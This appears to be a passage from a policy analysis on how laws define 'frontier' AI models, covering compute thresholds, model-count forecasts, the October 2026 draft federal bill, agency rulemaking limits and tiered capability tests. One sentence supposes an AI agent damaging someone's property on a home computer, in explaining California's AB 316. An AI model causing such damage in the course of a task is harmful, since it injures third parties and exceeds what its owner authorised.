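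Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers providers that fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable output of such material, and deployers who use a system to make it. A private person who makes it at home would mainly be liable under national criminal law.

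Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 also apply to small models. Curl lists AB 621, which lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made them, and AB 316, which prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The owner of an AI agent that damaged another person's property while running on a home computer could not use that defence.

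Fraud and hacking are crimes regardless of where the model runs, but a local copy can make them harder to prove. Investigators can ask an online service for its records of a suspect's use, but if the suspect ran a local copy, the only record of what they asked the model may be on their own computer.

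## How can a threshold be kept from covering too much or too little?

No single number can prevent both errors for long. Raising a compute threshold exempts ordinary models that took a lot of computation to train, but it also exempts more of the efficient, capable ones. Lowering it does the reverse. Lawmakers can keep revising the number or add a second test based on what a model can do.

### How many models will the thresholds cover?

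In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. The researchers start from the total compute used for AI, which they assume will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and they admit that the weighting is subjective. They assume that 40 per cent of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute between larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest one.

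Epoch AI published its own projection a month later. It starts from how much companies will invest in the largest training run and includes a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
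| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The two forecasts are compatible. If Epoch AI's central count grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would reach about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within the other forecast's range.

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which favours models that are widely cited, expensive or popular. Smaller models often don't qualify. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. The forecasts will therefore miss more and more models above 10^25 FLOP as the leading models move further beyond that figure. They also leave out companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it. But they count some models that will never be released in Europe or the United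 States, so the laws there won't apply to those models.

The number of models above each threshold is uncertain. In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 operations and two were above 10^26. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful had passed 10^26, which looks closer to Epoch AI's conservative scenario than to its central projection of 10 by the start of that year. But companies have become secretive about training compute, so the public count is probably too low. David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he is right, the leading developers have all passed California's threshold, some perhaps with several models.

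### Why moving the number cannot fix both errors

The compute used for the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run is about ten times the size of the record holder from a year and a half earlier. A fixed threshold still covers models of the earlier size after they have become ordinary. The Center for Data Innovation calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It also worries that rules meant for a few exceptional models lose their focus when they cover a couple of hundred.

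Better training methods also cause the opposite error, because they let developers build more capable models below the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 already produces both errors, since it covers GPT-4 but misses the much better DeepSeek-V3.2. Raising it to 3 × 10^25 would exempt GPT-4, but probably also Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model of late 2026. Lowering it to 4 × 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3.2, but it would still cover GPT-4 and any other weak model trained with at least that much compute.

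### The October 2026 draft bill

This dispute reached Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the two House proposals.

Sacks objected the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. EconoTimes reports that on 30 November he argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models and that rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

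He is right that a compute threshold of 10^25 would by itself cover many start-ups. A training run of that size on Nvidia's B200 chips costs about $5 million to $9 million at the rental prices assumed earlier, and the price is falling.

But the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) set out in June also included a money test. It would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the money test, a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million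 would have no duties under it. Sacks's word "eventually" would still be partly justified, because the revenue threshold would rise only with inflation, while a growing share of all software revenue may count as AI revenue. If the bill drops the money test, his objection is much stronger.

The case for the lower threshold is that models trained with less than 10^26 operations may be dangerous. Anthropic bases its proposed scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but its section on scope gives no supporting figures. Kimi K2.5 provides better evidence. It nearly tied with Grok 4 on about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute, so a model trained with about a hundredth of the leaders' compute can be quite close to them in ability.

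A lower threshold does little if the duties and powers attached to it are weak. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The department could never set standards for the outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states would lose their power to regulate frontier AI. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is ten times higher. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic promised to revise the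 clause overriding state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Do developers stop just short?

Any fixed threshold gives a developer a reason to stop slightly below it, and that reason is stronger when the planned training run is only just above the threshold, because the developer gives up less performance. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a company cuts a planned run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^24. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found, the model's loss would be about 0.7 per cent higher, which few customers would notice. If the company had planned 10^26 FLOP, stopping at the same point would raise the loss by more than 12 per cent.

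If developers were doing this, their models should cluster just below the threshold. The public estimates show no such cluster, but they would be unlikely to reveal one. The open models discussed earlier range from about 4 × 10^24 to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and there are too few of them to distinguish a cluster from chance. Two reasonable methods of estimating the same model's compute also differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so estimates for models just below the threshold could fall on either side of it.

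GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations are not evidence that OpenAI was avoiding the 10^26 threshold either. OpenAI released the model after President Trump had revoked the federal reporting rule and before California enacted SB 53, so no American law then gave the company a reason to stay below 10^26. The EU could not impose fines until August 2026, and models planned with those fines in mind are only now appearing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* mentions another possible reaction, that companies may find releasing covered models less attractive, but its forecast does not account for this.

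### Who can change the definition?

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can raise or lower the threshold. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. This is quick for legislation, but the Commission has not yet used the power.

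California chose a slower method. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general change the definition by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. If the legislature adopted the first of these during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by almost two-thirds in a year.

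*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a definition written by elected legislators has more democratic legitimacy than one written by an agency and is harder to challenge in court. But an agency has more technical expertise and can act more often. The FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise its thresholds, so they could correct a threshold that covers too much but not one that covers too little. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against too much discretion.

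### What US law allows an agency to do

To set a new threshold, a federal agency must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the comments, publish a final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. If the rule is economically important, a White House office must also review it, which typically adds several months. If the process took 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability could fall almost fivefold in that time, and the new threshold would already be out of date when it took effect.

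An agency can speed up rulemaking by skipping some steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023, when it waived the usual waiting period for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period by statute or give the agency a deadline.

Companies can also challenge a threshold by arguing that the agency had no authority to set it. A federal energy law regulates "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better, unless it found that Congress had given the department the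 power to define the term. A statute that regulated "frontier models" without saying who may define them would be open to the same challenge.

Congress can explicitly tell an agency to define "frontier model" and keep the definition up to date. The instruction should not be too vague, because the Constitution limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. This limit, the nondelegation doctrine, is currently easy to satisfy, since a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground just twice, both times in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions itself and leave only details to agencies. If a majority adopted that view, Congress would probably have to state what a frontier definition is meant to capture as well as who writes it. Under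 the "major questions" doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance.

These doctrines apply to federal agencies. State agencies work under their own states' constitutions and procedures, so none of the doctrines would have applied if California's legislature had kept the attorney general's power.

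### Two models under five rules

Even with a faster procedure, a single number still covers some models it should leave out and misses others it should cover. The table compares other kinds of definition by applying them to two imaginary models released at the end of 2026. The small one took 6 × 10^24 operations to train and performs as well as the best models of eight months earlier. The large one took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and performs like the best models of two years earlier. A good definition would cover the small model and exempt the large one. The table assumes that the largest training run so far took 10^27 operations, Sacks's figure for the leading models.

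| Rule | Small, capable model | Large, mediocre model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 | Not covered | Covered |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | Not covered | Covered, until a run exceeds 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Performance within a year of the best | Covered | Not covered |
| Fixed threshold plus a capability test below it | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered |
| Tiers, with a short test from 10^24 upwards and stricter duties based on the result | Covered | Tested, then released from the stricter duties |

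A relative threshold can solve the regulator's staffing problem by keeping the number of new models it covers each year fairly steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a likely range of 6 to 35. Whether the count stays steady depends on how many companies can keep up with the leader. For a similar measure, Epoch AI projects 11 models in 2030 in its central scenario, 3 in its conservative one and 56 in its aggressive one.

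The relative rule also lets one company's decisions strongly affect everyone else's duties. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, its release in July 2025 would have raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25. GPT-5 would still have been covered a month later, but a model with the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not have been. Developers would also struggle to plan, because they rarely know how much compute their rivals have used. A regulator could publish the threshold each January, but anyone could then multiply it by ten to learn how much compute the leading model used.

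More seriously, this rule would widen the gap between the threshold and the compute needed for a dangerous ability, because the threshold would rise four- or fivefold a year while that compute kept falling. Keeping the number of covered models steady at 15 is convenient for the regulator, but more than 15 models could be dangerous.

A definition based on benchmark scores classifies both imaginary models correctly. The AI Act already describes high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a legislature could make that comparison precise by covering any model that scores at least as well as the best model from a year earlier. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, would almost certainly have qualified.

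A definition based on benchmark scores would cover many developers. Some models that run on a home computer would be close to the threshold or above it, since Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best models by no more than about a year. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have another model with a similar score, so the law would need a separate rule to exempt them. A model's result would also depend on which benchmarks were used, as it did when CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to test its model badly.

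A year is also the wrong measure of danger. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, but by then the definition would no longer cover it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, in consultation with companies, write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly, which is closer to the purpose of these laws. CAISI has the experience to do this, but the definition would apply only to a finished model, which is too late for duties such as protecting the parameters during training.

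Adding a capability test to a fixed threshold keeps the early warning that compute provides. The test in the early draft of California's SB 1047 compared models with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, so the standard would not have risen as the leading models improved. A federal law with the same kind of test should explicitly let an agency state how much compute is enough to meet that standard in a given year. Otherwise, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns, a developer could challenge each updated figure in court. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 operations can also cover smaller models, without a fixed standard, but in both cases somebody has to notice the small model and test it.

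A law could use tiers to avoid covering too much or too little. If training a model took more than 10^24 operations, the law could require its developer to report the total and run a short standard test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and biology. The full duties would apply to a small model that showed these abilities, while the developer of a large model that didn't would owe nothing more. The compute threshold would serve as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, set low enough to find efficient models. Developers would also have less reason to keep training just below the threshold, since crossing it would bring only a small duty and any further duties would depend on the model's abilities.

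The drawback is that many more developers would be involved, because a run of 10^24 operations now costs less than $1 million on the newest chips. Sacks's complaint about fixed costs would apply more strongly than at 10^25 unless the test was cheap, and governments could help by supplying it free or running it themselves. The lower threshold would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then in about 21 months developers could match the small model with less than 10^24 operations, and someone would need the power to lower the threshold again.
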